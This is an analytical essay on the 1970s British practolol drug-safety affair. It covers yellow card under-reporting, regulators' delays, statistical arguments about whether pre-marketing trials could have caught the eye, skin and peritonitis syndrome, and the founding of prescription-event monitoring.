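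The yellow card scheme was supposed to pick up this kind of harm, and it almost completely failed to. Tierney returned to the subject in a second debate in 1977 and quoted an official annual report for 1975. Before the June 1974 letter, the committee had received "only one adverse report" of eye damage in nearly three years. Afterwards doctors sent in more than 200 cases retrospectively, according to Hansard. (Practolol had been on sale for four years by then, not three, and Tierney did not explain the difference.)

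It is harder to say how many cards about skin reactions had arrived. David Owen, the health minister, said only that there had been "a number of reports of adverse reactions" before June 1974, and that these "were not of a nature to cause serious concern". His answer in Hansard gives no breakdown, and some of the reports may well have described rashes. Morris said that few cases of the new eye and skin reactions had been reported even by July 1974, when ICI was about to send its first warning.

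The committee received 460 reports about practolol in 1974, and Morris credited ICI's two letters with prompting many of them. William Inman, a doctor who worked for the committee, told a conference in October 1975 that it received 3,000 to 4,000 reports a year (Knox, *Conference on adverse drug reactions*). By those figures, practolol accounted for more than a tenth of a typical year's reports.

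In the summer of 1974, doctors began to suspect practolol in a larger share of cases, and they probably also reported a larger share of their suspicions. The drug had not suddenly become more dangerous, and the number of people taking it had no reason to jump. Eric Deakins, the minister who answered Tierney in 1977, told the House that many of the reports concerned symptoms that doctors had seen earlier without connecting them with practolol.

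The backlog took years to clear. According to Hansard, the committee had received 1,034 reports by the end of November 1975, 1,261 a year later and 1,623 a year after that. Most of the about 2,300 suspected reactions reported by May 1979 dated from 1974 or earlier, which means at least 1,150. Doctors had sent only 460 reports in 1974 and apparently few before that, so several hundred people who were already ill by the end of that year must have been missing from the committee's files.

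Ministers were not always frank about this. In April 1976 Owen told the Commons that the committee had received the reports "in the course of routine monitoring of all drugs" (Hansard (1976)). That is true of the cards, but it suggests that the monitoring uncovered the problem, when nearly all the known eye reports came in after doctors had read about it in a journal or heard from ICI. Deakins gave a better defence, saying that the scheme had been invaluable in showing how grave the syndrome was. It did help once people knew what to look for, as when Brown and colleagues found further cases of peritonitis through the committee.

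### Did doctors fail to suspect, or fail to report?

Inman had a list of reasons why doctors kept quiet even when they suspected a drug, which he called the "seven deadly sins". Tierney read it to the House:

1. complacency, the belief that only safe drugs reach the market;
2. fear of being sued;
3. guilt about having harmed a patient;
4. the ambition to collect and publish a personal series of cases;
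5. ignorance of what to report;
6. diffidence about reporting a mere suspicion;
7. lethargy.

Complacency might stop a doctor from suspecting a drug, but the others mostly stop a doctor from reporting a suspicion, so they can't easily explain why there was just one card about eyes. If doctors had suspected practolol in all of the 200 eye cases but reported only two in 53, the rate Crooks gives for deaths among women on the pill, the committee would still have received seven or eight cards. The comparison is rough, since some of the 200 cases may have had nothing to do with the drug, but it suggests that most of the doctors didn't suspect practolol.

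The official response to practolol was largely to urge doctors to report more. The committee sent out a revised yellow card twice within a year, and the government had a reminder printed in prescription pads. Reports increased, especially in late 1976. More reports are useful, but reminders do little to bring in reports of a reaction that no doctor suspects.

Doctors sometimes fail to report even the drug harms they recognise, and this problem has persisted. *Visual Impairment Owing to Adverse Drug Reaction* found that of 17 British patients whose sight a drug had permanently damaged, only seven had definitely been reported to the regulator. Seven of the 17 had taken ethambutol, a tuberculosis drug with a well-established risk to the eyes, and doctors were known to have reported just one of those seven. The doctors in these cases knew that a drug had caused the damage, whereas before June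 1974 doctors generally did not know that practolol was harming their patients.

### What a family doctor could see

Family doctors prescribed much of the practolol and saw most of the early symptoms. An example with invented figures shows why so few of them recognised the syndrome. Suppose a doctor has four patients on practolol and the drug injures one patient in a hundred each year. The doctor can expect one case every 25 years. Over four years, about one such doctor in seven would see any cases, and about one in ninety would see two or more.

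A single case gives a doctor little evidence against a drug when the symptoms look ordinary. Skegg and Doll wrote that adverse reactions "often masquerade as coincidental disease", and that doctors who are enthusiastic about a new treatment may be reluctant to blame it. Deakins mentioned that a doctor might also hold back a report for fear of unfairly damaging a useful drug's reputation.

The timing also misled people. A new medicine is an obvious suspect when a patient develops a rash a week after starting it, but most of the Danish patients reacted to practolol only after it had become one of their usual pills.

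Another reason was the division of medicine into specialties. A patient with the full syndrome might see a dermatologist about the rash, an eye surgeon about dry eyes, an ear specialist about deafness and, later, a general surgeon about a blocked bowel. Each specialist saw many patients but usually only one part of the disease. They would all write back to the family doctor, who was therefore the one person likely to know about all the symptoms, but only in a single patient. This is probably why the syndrome emerged piecemeal, with the eyes and skin in June 1974 and the abdomen in December.

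Late onset cannot account for all four years, though. A patient who started practolol in the month it was launched and took 18 months to react, the average for the slower Danish cases, would have fallen ill around the end of 1971. Teeling Smith, whose paper came from the industry-funded Office of Health Economics, added that early use of the drug was fairly limited, so there were few people to fall ill at first. Late onset and limited use could together explain why little was reported in the first two years, and perhaps in part of the third. But Teeling Smith also said that the first reports "did not appear until 1974", which overlooks the letters of 1972 and 1973, when there were already some cases to notice, even if not yet many.

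### How specialists found the pattern

Morris told the Commons that in 1974 some specialists realised they were seeing new types of skin and eye disease almost exclusively in people who were taking practolol or had taken it. Family doctors had referred patients with the more severe reactions to these specialists. After seeing a number of such cases, the specialists told ICI, and some of them published their findings.

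Referrals brought cases from many doctors to the same specialists. Suppose an eye clinic receives patients from 200 of the imaginary doctors above, who have eight new cases a year between them. If they refer half, the clinic sees four new cases a year, while most of the doctors have still seen none.

Numbers alone would not have been enough, because eye clinics also see many dry eyes that have nothing to do with any drug. But the specialists knew the usual diseases well enough to tell that this scarring was different, so they could separate out a small group of odd cases and then ask what those patients shared. If one in twenty elderly patients at a clinic took practolol, the chance that five odd cases would all be taking it by coincidence would be one in 3.2 million. This calculation is simplified, because specialists choose which cases count as odd, and they may do so partly because they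 have begun to suspect something. Still, "almost exclusively" describes an association strong enough to remain convincing after allowing for a good deal of this bias.

Few if any family doctors in the country could have assembled a series like the one that Wright published in March 1975.

This way of finding a harm is slow. Patients with mild symptoms tend to stay with their family doctors, so specialists see the disease only when it has become serious, and with practolol some of the eye damage was permanent. Specialists may also wait for several cases before they speak up. This is scientifically sensible, since a single case proves little, but it can also involve Inman's fourth sin, because a doctor who is saving up cases for a paper has a reason not to report each one on a yellow card.

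Practolol's harm was discovered in the usual way. *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs* (Venning, 1983) traced how doctors had discovered 18 important adverse reactions, and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdotal report. Thalidomide's harm, too, had come to light because an observant doctor made the connection. The government set up the yellow card scheme after thalidomide to improve on this, but in the scheme's first big test, a letter to a journal still raised the alarm first.

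### Were the regulators too slow?

The syndrome had been recognised by June 1974, but general sales of practolol continued for nearly 14 months after the letter in the *British Medical Journal*. The committee did not write to doctors in its own name until about seven months after that letter. Tierney asked why it had not done so in July 1974, when ICI did.

Abraham and Davis attribute the delay to "reluctant regulation". In their account, British regulators were unwilling to take the initiative in issuing warning letters and required "certainty" before they would act to withdraw a product, partly because they were committed to protecting the industry. They also argue that conflicts with industry interests prevented Britain from building more rigorous monitoring even after practolol.

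The government offered several defences over several years. Morris said that a reaction which is "infrequent and is unexpected" may take considerable time to recognise. He said that in July 1974 Sir Eric Scowen, the committee's chairman, had held a meeting about the first reports, where it was agreed that ICI should write to doctors. Gerard Vaughan added in 1979 that the committee decided to issue its own warning when the reports grew in number and severity, according to Hansard. To explain why practolol stayed on sale, Morris said that cardiologists had advised the committee that stopping treatment suddenly could be hazardous for people with heart complaints.

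The first part of this defence is convincing for the years before June 1974. A regulator with one card about eyes, among thousands about other things, had little chance of spotting a new disease. A more suspicious committee might have followed up the letters of 1972 and 1973 and examined a few dozen practolol patients, but it would have needed a reason to single out practolol from all the other drugs that had prompted a couple of worrying letters. Reluctance to regulate therefore explains very little of the delay in this period.

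The low number of reports is a much weaker excuse for the second half of 1974. The committee knew from its own work on the contraceptive pill that doctors might report only a small fraction of even fatal reactions, so it should have assumed that a few reports of a strange new eye disease meant there were many more cases. The committee left the first letter to ICI, which wrote to all doctors and mentioned that it had consulted the committee. But a warning from the regulator might have carried more weight than one from the company that sold the drug.

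The committee's own letter came in January 1975, within weeks of the first published report of peritonitis. This timing fits Vaughan's account, because peritonitis was plainly more dangerous than a rash. It also fits Abraham and Davis's account, because regulators who insisted on overwhelming evidence would have waited until something worse appeared. The dates alone don't show which account is right.

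Statisticians and drug companies were arguing at the time about how much evidence should justify a warning. At the October 1975 conference that Knox summarised, David Finney said that the committee should warn doctors when the evidence "pointed fairly strongly" towards danger. He wanted it to act without hesitation to protect the community, but also to tell a company early if it was considering action to stop the use of a drug, and to avoid damaging the manufacturer's good name unnecessarily. E. D. Quantock, who spoke for the industry, said that many people were uneasy because the data behind the committee's judgements often seemed to lack validity. The committee was therefore under pressure to hold back, though these speeches are not evidence of what its members decided about practolol or why.

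The danger of sudden withdrawal was a good reason not to stop everybody's tablets at once, but it applied only to people already on the drug. In the summer or autumn of 1974, the committee could have advised doctors not to start new patients on practolol unless no other drug was suitable, and to move existing patients gradually to another medicine where possible. ICI had already told doctors to stop the drug immediately in anyone with the eye and skin symptoms, so it evidently thought the risk worth taking for those patients. Instead, the committee's January letter recommended careful observation of everyone on the drug.

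Teeling Smith defended the slower course on the grounds that practolol was "a lifesaving medicine", which made its benefits and harms difficult to balance. Practolol probably did save the lives of some patients with dangerous heart rhythms, and the 1975 restrictions kept it available to them in hospitals. That argument is a poor one for giving it to people with high blood pressure and healthy lungs, who could have taken another beta-blocker that was at least as effective. The hardest cases were people with both angina and asthma, who might have had no good substitute. A rule that distinguished between these groups was possible in 1974, and the ministers did not explain in their answers why it took until the following summer.

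The government's account explains most of the first four years, and the cardiologists' advice explains why existing patients could not all stop at once. Abraham and Davis's charge best fits the committee's silence in the second half of 1974 and the continued sale to new patients until July 1975. It is hard to say how many people each delay injured, because the government said that most of the reactions occurred "before or during 1974", a period that includes the six months after the first warning.

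Ministers turned down requests for an independent inquiry in 1976 and 1979. They pointed instead to reviews by the Medicines Commission, an independent advisory body, and by the committee, whose own conduct was in question.

### Still on prescription in 1976

Neither account explains what happened to one of Tierney's constituents in Birmingham, who said he was still taking practolol in June 1976, almost a year after ICI had withdrawn it from general sale. He mostly renewed his prescription by telephone, without seeing a doctor. His chemist had doubted for some months whether he should be on the drug but kept supplying it until the stock ran out. The man then told his medical centre about the ban. When Tierney raised the case in the Commons on 6 August, Morris said he was surprised and promised an urgent investigation. On 11 August the man received another prescription for practolol, and Tierney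 had a copy of it.

It may have been a rare case. Roland Moyle, another health minister, said in October 1976 that he had heard of no others (Hansard (1976)). But that summer the committee had reminded doctors that practolol was for certain hospital patients only, and admitted that it could not be sure they were observing the restriction. In 1977 another MP told Tierney that he believed a constituent had received a prescription for the drug the week before. A warning letter to doctors did not reach a patient who never saw his doctor, and some chemists evidently still had stock after ICI withdrew the drug.

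Many people who had already been injured also heard nothing from their doctors. Tierney started with one case in his constituency and found six more after an article in the Birmingham *Sunday Mercury*. By 1977 the action group he chaired had received more than 800 letters, most from people who had learned about the side effects from the press or radio. Some of these people will have been mistaken about the cause of their illness, but even those who were right could not report it on a yellow card themselves.

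## Could any test before marketing have found it?

A test before marketing could probably have found the syndrome, although no test aimed specifically at it would have. Nobody in 1970 could have described the disease or its mechanism, and animals did not get it. But hundreds of people had taken practolol in ICI's own trials, some for up to two years. A few probably had sore eyes or scaly skin, and doctors would normally have told the organisers about these symptoms only if they blamed the drug.

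### What ICI's trials recorded

R. A. Wiseman's 1971 review of the company's experience covered unwanted effects in 2,100 patients. Of these, 900 took practolol by mouth, including 223 who took it for between six months and two years. The other 1,200 presumably had it by injection. The review reported seven rashes of various types and no eye complaints.

Skegg and Doll re-examined these figures in 1977 and thought them far lower than later experience would have led them to expect. They did not accuse ICI of hiding anything, and they considered the trials as large and careful as those for most new drugs. In their view, ICI had done more than the rules required by publishing its results.

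The absence of any eye complaints would be odd even if practolol did not affect the eyes. Most heart patients are middle-aged or old, and in any large group of them a few will get conjunctivitis or a stye. Suppose that one patient in 200 would have an eye complaint during a trial. The chance that none of 900 patients would have one is 0.995⁹⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent. If the rate were one in 50, the chance would be about one in 80 million. These rates are guesses, and many of the 900 took the drug only briefly. Still, it is much easier to believe that some patients had eye trouble that their doctors didn't think worth reporting than that none had any.

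Some trials were also tiny. *A Controlled Trial of Practolol in Mild Hypertension* (Chaput de Saintonge, Roberts and colleagues, 1974) compared practolol with a placebo in 15 people with raised blood pressure. Each patient took both, in random order, in 12-week blocks. Ten patients finished, the drug lowered their blood pressure, and none of the five who dropped out had had serious unwanted effects. The trial appeared in October 1974, too late to affect the launch. Giving each patient both treatments is an efficient way to measure blood pressure, which changes quickly, but a bad way to look for slow damage. An eye that practolol had begun to injure in one block might not become sore until the next, when the patient was taking the placebo.

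### Would animals have shown it?

Alfred Morris told MPs that the animal tests before the launch had given no warning, but perhaps nobody had looked closely enough at the animals' eyes. Another long-term animal study of practolol was under way when the syndrome came to light. According to Hansard, researchers examined these animals very carefully for harm to the eyes, the skin or anything else, and found none.

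This is the most telling evidence about targeted tests, because the examiners knew what to look for in the animals. If ICI had checked laboratory animals for dry eyes and scaly skin in 1968, the results would probably have been reassuring, much as they would have been for a company that tested thalidomide in rats.

Morris did not give the species, the doses or the number of animals, so the study can't show that every species is resistant. A negative result could be due simply to testing too few animals. If practolol harmed one animal in a hundred, there would be only about a 40 per cent chance of any cases appearing in a study of 50 treated animals. Toxicologists usually make up for small numbers by giving large doses. This works well when a large enough dose will poison almost any animal, but much less well when only a few individuals react, as one would expect if the cause was an immune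 reaction.

ICI could also have measured tears in the people in its trials, since eye doctors had long been able to do this with a strip of filter paper hooked over the lower eyelid. But the company had no more reason to measure tears than to measure hearing, which practolol also turned out to damage in some patients.

A blood test for antinuclear antibodies is perhaps the targeted test most likely to have given a warning. These antibodies are typical of lupus, and practolol patients turned out to have them unusually often.

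But the test would have been very hard to interpret. The patients with the antibodies were not clearly the ones who fell ill, and some people taking another beta-blocker, acebutolol, developed the antibodies without getting the syndrome. A regulator relying on the test would have been about as suspicious of acebutolol as of practolol.

### How many patients would it take?

Morris told MPs that the harm had also been missed because detecting such reactions before marketing "would require clinical trials involving many thousands of patients". He argued that trials on that scale would be enormously expensive and would keep a valuable drug from people who needed it.

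Whether this is right depends on how common the harm was. If a drug harms a fraction p of the people who take it, the chance that a trial with n treated patients includes at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because each patient escapes with probability 1 − p, and the trial has no cases only if all n of them escape. Here is what that means for groups of several sizes, including the 15 people with mild hypertension, ICI's 223 long-term patients and its 900 oral patients:

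| True risk | 15 patients | 223 patients | 900 patients | 3,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 59% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% | 2% | 9% | 26% |

The same reasoning works backwards. If n patients have taken a drug and none has suffered a particular harm, one way to estimate how common the harm could still be is to find the risk, p, that would give only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases. This means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. For small risks ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no cases among 223 patients, the true risk could still be as high as 3/223, or about one in 74. With none among 900, it could be as high as one in 300.

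However, the rule of three assumes that any case would have been recorded. If trial doctors passed on only one eye complaint in ten, 223 patients would be about as informative as 22 with complete records, and the upper limit would rise to 3/22, or more than 13 per cent. ICI's report of no eye complaints would then be compatible with practolol harming the eyes of one long-term patient in eight.

Morris was right about the many thousands in the case of sclerosing peritonitis. By July 1976 the Committee on Safety of Medicines had 60 to 70 reported cases, according to a count that Sydney Tierney read to the Commons. With sales of around 250,000 patient-years, that is about one case for every 3,800 years of treatment. By the rule of three, a trial would have needed about 11,500 patient-years to have a 95 per cent chance of including one case. Doctors must have missed some cases, but if the true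 number was three times as high, the trial would still have needed nearly 4,000 patient-years, and investigators could have learned little from a single blocked bowel.

The same count included nearly 500 eye reactions and about as many skin reactions, which were much easier to overlook or attribute to something else. Earlier in 1977, Skegg and Doll had compared practolol and propranolol in *The Lancet* and written that the reactions "were demonstrable in a study of 71 patients in general practice".

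A harm has to be common to show up in so small a group. Suppose that all 71 had taken practolol, and that 2 per cent of similar people would have had an eye complaint anyway. One or two complaints would be unremarkable, but five or more would happen by chance less than one time in fifty. About five people, or 7 per cent of the group, would therefore need to have complaints before anyone could be fairly confident of an excess. This is only a rough guide to what the comparison must have involved, but detecting a harm that common did not require a trial of many thousands, and ICI's long-term patients alone were three times as numerous as this group.

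### Patients who had not taken it for long enough

The calculations so far ignore how long each patient took practolol. But most of the patients Søndergaard and colleagues described reacted only after long treatment, 18 months on average. Wiseman's 223 patients had taken the drug for between six months and two years. If their treatment times were spread evenly over that range, only a third, about 74 people, would have reached 18 months.

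Now suppose that practolol harms one patient in a hundred, but only after 18 months. Only those 74 of the 223 patients could then show the harm, so the chance of seeing at least one case falls from 89 per cent to about 52. The real chance was probably even lower, because people join a trial at different times, and many have only recently started when the company adds up its results.

More patients would not have solved this. Treating a thousand people for three months and treating 125 people for two years both provide 250 patient-years, but the larger group would have been almost useless for finding a harm that takes over a year to appear. Short treatment could still give some warning. In a hospital monitoring programme, doctors attributed three skin reactions to practolol among 198 patients, even during short-term use, and none to propranolol in a similar group. But doctors expect a few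 mild rashes in a group that size from a new medicine.

The peritonitis could take even longer to appear. One woman took practolol for three years and fell ill 18 months after she had stopped. Her doctors at first suspected an ovarian tumour. No ordinary trial would still have been following her by then. *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction* used the original yellow cards in 2007 to work out how long this part of the syndrome took to develop, but ICI had no such cards in the late 1960s and could not have known how long a trial needed to last. Two years is a reasonable length for a trial to find the eye and skin disease, but that judgement relies on the average delay in the Danish series, which had not been published then.

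### The heart attack trial

Doctors eventually ran a large, fairly long trial of practolol. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975) describes a double-blind controlled trial in 3,038 people recovering from heart attacks. The treated group took 200 milligrams twice a day, starting one to four weeks after the attack. The organisers had planned to include 4,000 people and treat them for at least a year, but stopped early because of the serious eye, skin and abdominal reactions "reported elsewhere".

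The way this trial ended suggests that a bigger trial would not have been enough. It had thousands of patients and a proper comparison group, yet its organisers said they stopped it because of what other doctors had seen in ordinary practice. If about 1,500 of the patients were on practolol and 5 per cent of them had eye complaints, against 2 per cent of the others, there would have been about 76 complaints in one group and 30 in the other. Anyone who had counted them would have seen the difference, probably even with half as many patients.

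The organisers found that significantly more people had to leave the practolol group because of suspected adverse reactions. The trial was double-blind, so neither the patients nor their doctors were told who was getting the drug. This makes the finding good evidence that practolol was causing reactions of some kind, though not perfect evidence, because a beta-blocker slows the pulse and a doctor could often guess who was taking it. But the reactions may have been mostly familiar ones, and a total that combines these with eye problems can rise without revealing a new disease. In the hospital programme, doctors attributed reactions to practolol in 20 of the 198 patients, and 15 of these were heart problems such as a very slow pulse, heart failure or low blood pressure.

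The trial also bears on Morris's worry about delay. Fewer people died in the practolol group, and fewer died suddenly, although the benefit was almost confined to patients whose heart attack had damaged the front of the heart. Keeping an effective beta-blocker off the market might therefore have led to more deaths. However, the researchers thought the benefit came from blocking beta receptors, not from anything specific to practolol, and they recommended a different beta-blocker. Propranolol was already available in 1970, so a longer wait for practolol would have mattered most to people with asthma or bronchitis and rather little to most other patients.

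### Writing down everything

Skegg and Doll argued that the weakness lay in what trial doctors reported. The rules required manufacturers to report "all adverse reactions, whether major or minor", but this covered a complaint only if a doctor had decided it was a reaction. Even with a rash, which makes most doctors think of drugs, it is extremely difficult to tell whether a particular drug is responsible.

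If the doctors in an angina trial had instead sent every complaint to the trial's centre, somebody there might have noticed that eleven of 223 patients on practolol had eye trouble, compared with four of 223 controls, even if most of the doctors had seen only one such patient.

This would have taken extra work, but not a different kind of trial. Doctors already asked patients about their symptoms, and Skegg and Doll thought that recording and coding the answers need not make a trial longer. They were less sure about how to ask. A checklist brings out more symptoms but may make it harder to detect the important ones, presumably because patients tick many trivial complaints. It also includes only symptoms that somebody thought of in advance, so one drawn up in 1968 might well have left out dry eyes. Questionnaires that patients filled in themselves were another possibility.

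It would be unfair to blame ICI for not using a method that nobody had invented, but the main idea was older than practolol. In 1965 David Finney had recommended recording adverse events, although he had in mind the monitoring of drugs already on sale. *Recognition of unwanted effects of drugs* (Doll, 1969) discussed the general problem in the *British Medical Journal* a year before the launch. Recording events in trials as well was a fairly small step. But ICI did what careful companies did at the time, and recording events in trials was not normal practice in 1970. Skegg and Doll still had to argue for it seven years later.

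### When does a complaint become a signal?

There was an 89 per cent chance of at least one case among 223 patients, but a case could have occurred without anyone noticing that the drug was harmful. If 2 per cent of people like these have eye complaints anyway, four or five of the 223 would have had one on a placebo, and an extra case would not have stood out.

Suppose instead that practolol raised the rate from 2 to 5 per cent. (These figures are invented, since nobody recorded the real ones.) A standard way to judge such a difference is to divide it by the amount of variation that chance alone would produce:

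z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p) × 2/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p is their average and n is the number of patients in each group. If the drug has no effect, z will be beyond about 2 in either direction only one time in twenty, so statisticians often think a difference deserves attention when z passes 2. With 223 patients in each group, eleven complaints against four or five gives a z of about 1.7. With 900 in each group, 45 against 18 gives about 3.5.

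The counts would vary around these averages. A trial with 223 patients in each group would have about a 40 per cent chance of reaching the usual threshold for statistical significance, and one with 900 in each group would have about a 93 per cent chance. ICI had 900 oral patients, but only 223 had taken the drug for six months or more, so its position was much closer to that of the smaller trial. If practolol had raised the rate to 7 per cent, as the rough calculation for the 71 patients suggests it might have, a trial with 223 in each group would give a z of about 2.5 and would be more likely than not to detect the increase.

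Open recording also makes false alarms more likely. If clerks sort complaints into 100 categories and the drug affects none of them, about five will look different by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm down to 5 per cent, the statistician would have to raise the threshold for z to about 3.5, and a trial with 900 patients in each group would then have only a 50 per cent chance of detecting the eye complaints. But that standard is very strict when a positive result is only a reason to look further. Five false alarms would mean five groups of patients to examine, and an eye doctor could have examined the patients with sore eyes in an afternoon or two.

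Detection would also have depended heavily on how the complaints were coded. If clerks had split the same eye complaints equally among three headings, conjunctivitis, dry eyes and other eye trouble, then with 900 patients per group, z would have been about 2 for each heading instead of 3.5 for all of them together. The analyst would have seen three unremarkable differences instead of one large one. Skegg and Doll knew to compare eye complaints and rashes because doctors had described the syndrome three years earlier. An analyst in 1969 would have had to group the complaints sensibly without knowing that eyes were important.

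A test would also have needed a comparison group. Wiseman's totals covered only people who had taken practolol, so they couldn't show an excess without a known normal rate. Doctors could hardly keep people with angina on placebo for two years, so controls were hardest to find for the patients of most interest. Patients taking propranolol could have served as controls, because they had the same heart trouble and saw their doctors just as often.

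The safest design would have assigned patients to practolol or propranolol at random. If doctors had chosen, they would have given practolol to the patients with asthma, who are also prone to eczema and to the itchy eyes of hay fever. The practolol group might then have had more rashes and sore eyes even if the drug were harmless. But a randomised trial would have had to leave out patients with asthma, the people practolol was meant for, because they could not safely take propranolol.

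General practice also had some of the material for such comparisons. In *Assessment of the "E" book as a tool for drug monitoring*, Skegg, Richards and Doll linked two years of prescriptions for 10,453 people to the illnesses their family doctors had noted in a type of register called an "E" book. They found that the method could detect adverse effects without anyone having to suspect the drug first. But too few doctors kept these books for it to detect most of the serious hazards, such as cancer. Even with complete records, detecting a rare harm requires data on a large number of people.

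### What might a warning in 1970 have changed?

A modest excess of sore eyes would probably not have kept practolol off the market. The drug seemed to meet a real need, the complaint would have looked minor, and Abraham and Davis describe the regulators as reluctant to obstruct new drugs. The committee might quite reasonably have decided that relief from angina outweighed gritty eyes.

It could still have made a great difference. Skegg and Doll pointed out that trials can raise inconclusive suspicions that are still good enough to guide the monitoring of a drug after its release. If ICI had seen eleven eye complaints against four, it could have sent those eleven patients to an eye specialist, who might have found the lack of tears and perhaps the scarring. ICI could then have told doctors at the launch to stop the drug in anyone whose eyes became dry or sore, much the same advice as it gave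 in July 1974. A line about eyes on the data sheet would have given doctors a reason to suspect the drug four years earlier.

The trials could not have found the peritonitis, because it was too rare and often took too long to develop. But Skegg and Doll noted that a minor complaint can be a clue to a more serious harm, as it would have been with practolol. Doctors who stopped the tablets because of sore eyes would probably have spared some of those patients a bowel operation, even without knowing of the risk.

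Skegg and Doll claimed only that recording events "might have revealed" the eye damage before 1970, and that seems about right. ICI had 223 long-term patients, no certainty about controls and no idea which complaints were important, so it could easily have recorded everything and still missed the damage. Morris was right that the tests had not predicted the syndrome, and the animal study suggests that even a test designed with hindsight might have failed. He overstated the difficulty when he said that only a trial of many thousands could have found such reactions. The blocked bowels would have needed a trial that large, but the sore eyes and rashes were common enough to look for among the patients ICI already had.

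## How does prescription-event monitoring work?

Prescription-event monitoring is a British method of looking for unwanted effects of a new drug once it is on sale. A central office uses prescriptions to identify patients taking the drug. Some months later, it asks each patient's doctor to report every medical event since treatment began, and its staff then check whether any event is more common than expected. Unlike the yellow card scheme, the method does not rely on anyone suspecting that the drug caused an event.

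### From Finney's idea to an office in Southampton

The method grew out of David Finney's 1965 proposal to record events in people taking drugs already on sale. The yellow card scheme, then about a year old, did not list the people taking a drug, and without that list nobody could work out how often events happened.

Practolol revived the idea, and in 1976 a minister suggested that doctors might record any symptom in patients on a new drug. Several rival schemes followed in 1977, the year Skegg and Doll argued for recording events in trials. Colin Dollery and Michael Rawlins, two clinical pharmacologists, proposed registering the patients who received a new drug. William Inman, the doctor who had listed the "seven deadly sins" of non-reporting, called his version "recorded release".

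Lawson and Henry, in *Monitoring adverse reactions to new drugs*, also considered who should do the monitoring. They thought a subgroup of the Committee on Safety of Medicines, a royal college or a drug company would be less than ideal. A company has an obvious conflict of interest, and a committee that has cleared a drug may be slow to find fault with it. They preferred an independent university body with a central grant or, surprisingly, a body run by the drug industry's trade association.

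Their detailed studies would mostly have been case-control studies, in which researchers start with people who have a certain illness and check whether they took the drug more often than similar people without it. This is an efficient way to investigate a rare disease, but researchers must choose the illness first, and before 1974 nobody would have chosen dry eyes.

The government moved slowly. In June 1979, five years after the letter that exposed practolol's harms, Gerard Vaughan told the Commons that he saw "no need to establish an additional body". According to Hansard (1979), the committee was still consulting the professions and the industry about better monitoring of drugs on sale.

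Inman had worked for the committee since the 1960s and had seen its cards miss practolol's harms. He wanted a second national scheme to work alongside them, but by 1979 he seemed unlikely to get one from inside the government. He left and, in 1980, set up the Drug Surveillance Research Unit, later renamed the Drug Safety Research Unit, at the University of Southampton. Kiyoshi Kubota, a doctor who had spent more than four years at the unit, wrote an unusually frank account of how it worked in his thesis, *Within-drug comparison for Prescription-Event Monitoring (PEM)* (1996). He calls prescription-event monitoring "a direct result of the practolol affair".

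Inman aimed to detect harms that doctors had failed to recognise and that affected more than one in 1,000 of the first 10,000 or so patients. At exactly that rate, 10,000 patients would produce ten cases on average, with only about a 3 per cent chance of fewer than five. Ten cases of a rare blood disease would certainly stand out. But if 2.4 per cent of patients have an eye complaint in an ordinary year, 10,000 patients will have about 240, give or take 15 or so, and nobody would notice ten more.

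He also wanted the scheme to allow long follow-up, cost little and be easy for doctors. It should not influence what they prescribed or add to their legal risks, the fear of which was one of his seven sins.

### Finding the patients

The list of patients came from the Prescription Pricing Authority, which handled all the prescriptions that family doctors in England wrote for NHS patients so that it could work out the payments. It processed more than 350 million items a year. Clerks did the work by hand until the end of the 1970s, and computers gradually took over during the 1980s. For the first couple of years, Inman's unit could monitor only four drugs at a time, because the clerks could not memorise and reliably spot more than four names.

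The procedure went like this:

1. A family doctor prescribed one of the chosen drugs, and the prescription reached the pricing authority in the usual way.
2. Clerks picked it out and sent a photocopy to Southampton.
3. The unit's staff sorted the copies by patient and found each person's earliest prescription.
4. Six or twelve months after that prescription, depending on the study, the unit posted a questionnaire, the green form, to the doctor.
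5. The doctor copied the events from the patient's notes and sent the form back.
6. Staff translated the doctor's words into standard terms and entered them on a computer.
7. Researchers calculated how often each event occurred and looked for any that seemed too common.

Doctors did not know that the unit would ask about a particular patient until the form arrived. This was deliberate, because a study can't affect doctors' choice of drug if they learn about it only after they have chosen. Some companies ran "monitoring" studies whose real purpose was to get doctors to start prescribing a new product, and Inman's unit campaigned against such studies.

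The first green forms, sent out in January 1982, concerned benoxaprofen and fenbufen, two new drugs for arthritis. Teeling Smith wrote that the unit asked 9,000 doctors about 16,000 patients and received more than 7,000 forms. Each doctor was asked about fewer than two patients on average, so the work was light, but more than half the forms had not come back.

The response rate improved somewhat. Kubota lists 41 drugs that the unit monitored between 1982 and 1994. On average it sent out about 20,500 forms per drug, and doctors returned 58 per cent of them. Some returned forms were unusable, for instance because the patient had changed doctors or had never taken the tablets. About 10,600 patients remained for a typical drug. The smallest group was 1,371, for the blood-pressure drug ramipril, and the largest was 16,204, for omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid.

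So the unit knew nothing about nearly half the patients it had identified. This would distort the results if doctors were more likely, or less likely, to return a form when something had gone wrong. Inman and a colleague found that the number of forms a doctor received had the most effect on whether they were returned. Doctors who prescribed many new drugs received many forms and returned a smaller share of them than doctors who received only one or two. That is mildly reassuring, because it depends on the doctor's workload rather than the patient's health. But doctors who prescribed many new drugs may also have had different kinds of patients, and Kubota admits that no study had fully established the effect of the missing forms.

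Another gap was that the pricing authority saw no hospital prescriptions, so the unit could not follow drugs that only hospitals used. It could have followed practolol tablets from 1970, but not the few patients who still received the drug in hospital after the 1975 restrictions.

The wait of six or twelve months gave events time to happen, but it prevented the unit from giving an early warning. Around 1987 the unit tried to fix this with a "Red Alert" scheme for four drugs. As soon as possible after a patient's first prescription, it sent the doctor a special yellow card to return if the patient had a serious suspected reaction. Many doctors misunderstood and used the cards for minor reactions or returned them to say that nothing had happened. The scheme doubled the unit's postal and clerical costs and was soon dropped.

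### "A broken leg is an EVENT"

The green form gave doctors a broad definition of an event. It included:

- any new diagnosis;
- any reason for sending the patient to a consultant or into hospital;
- any unexpected worsening, or improvement, of another illness;
- any suspected drug reaction;
- any other complaint that the doctor had thought important enough to write in the notes.

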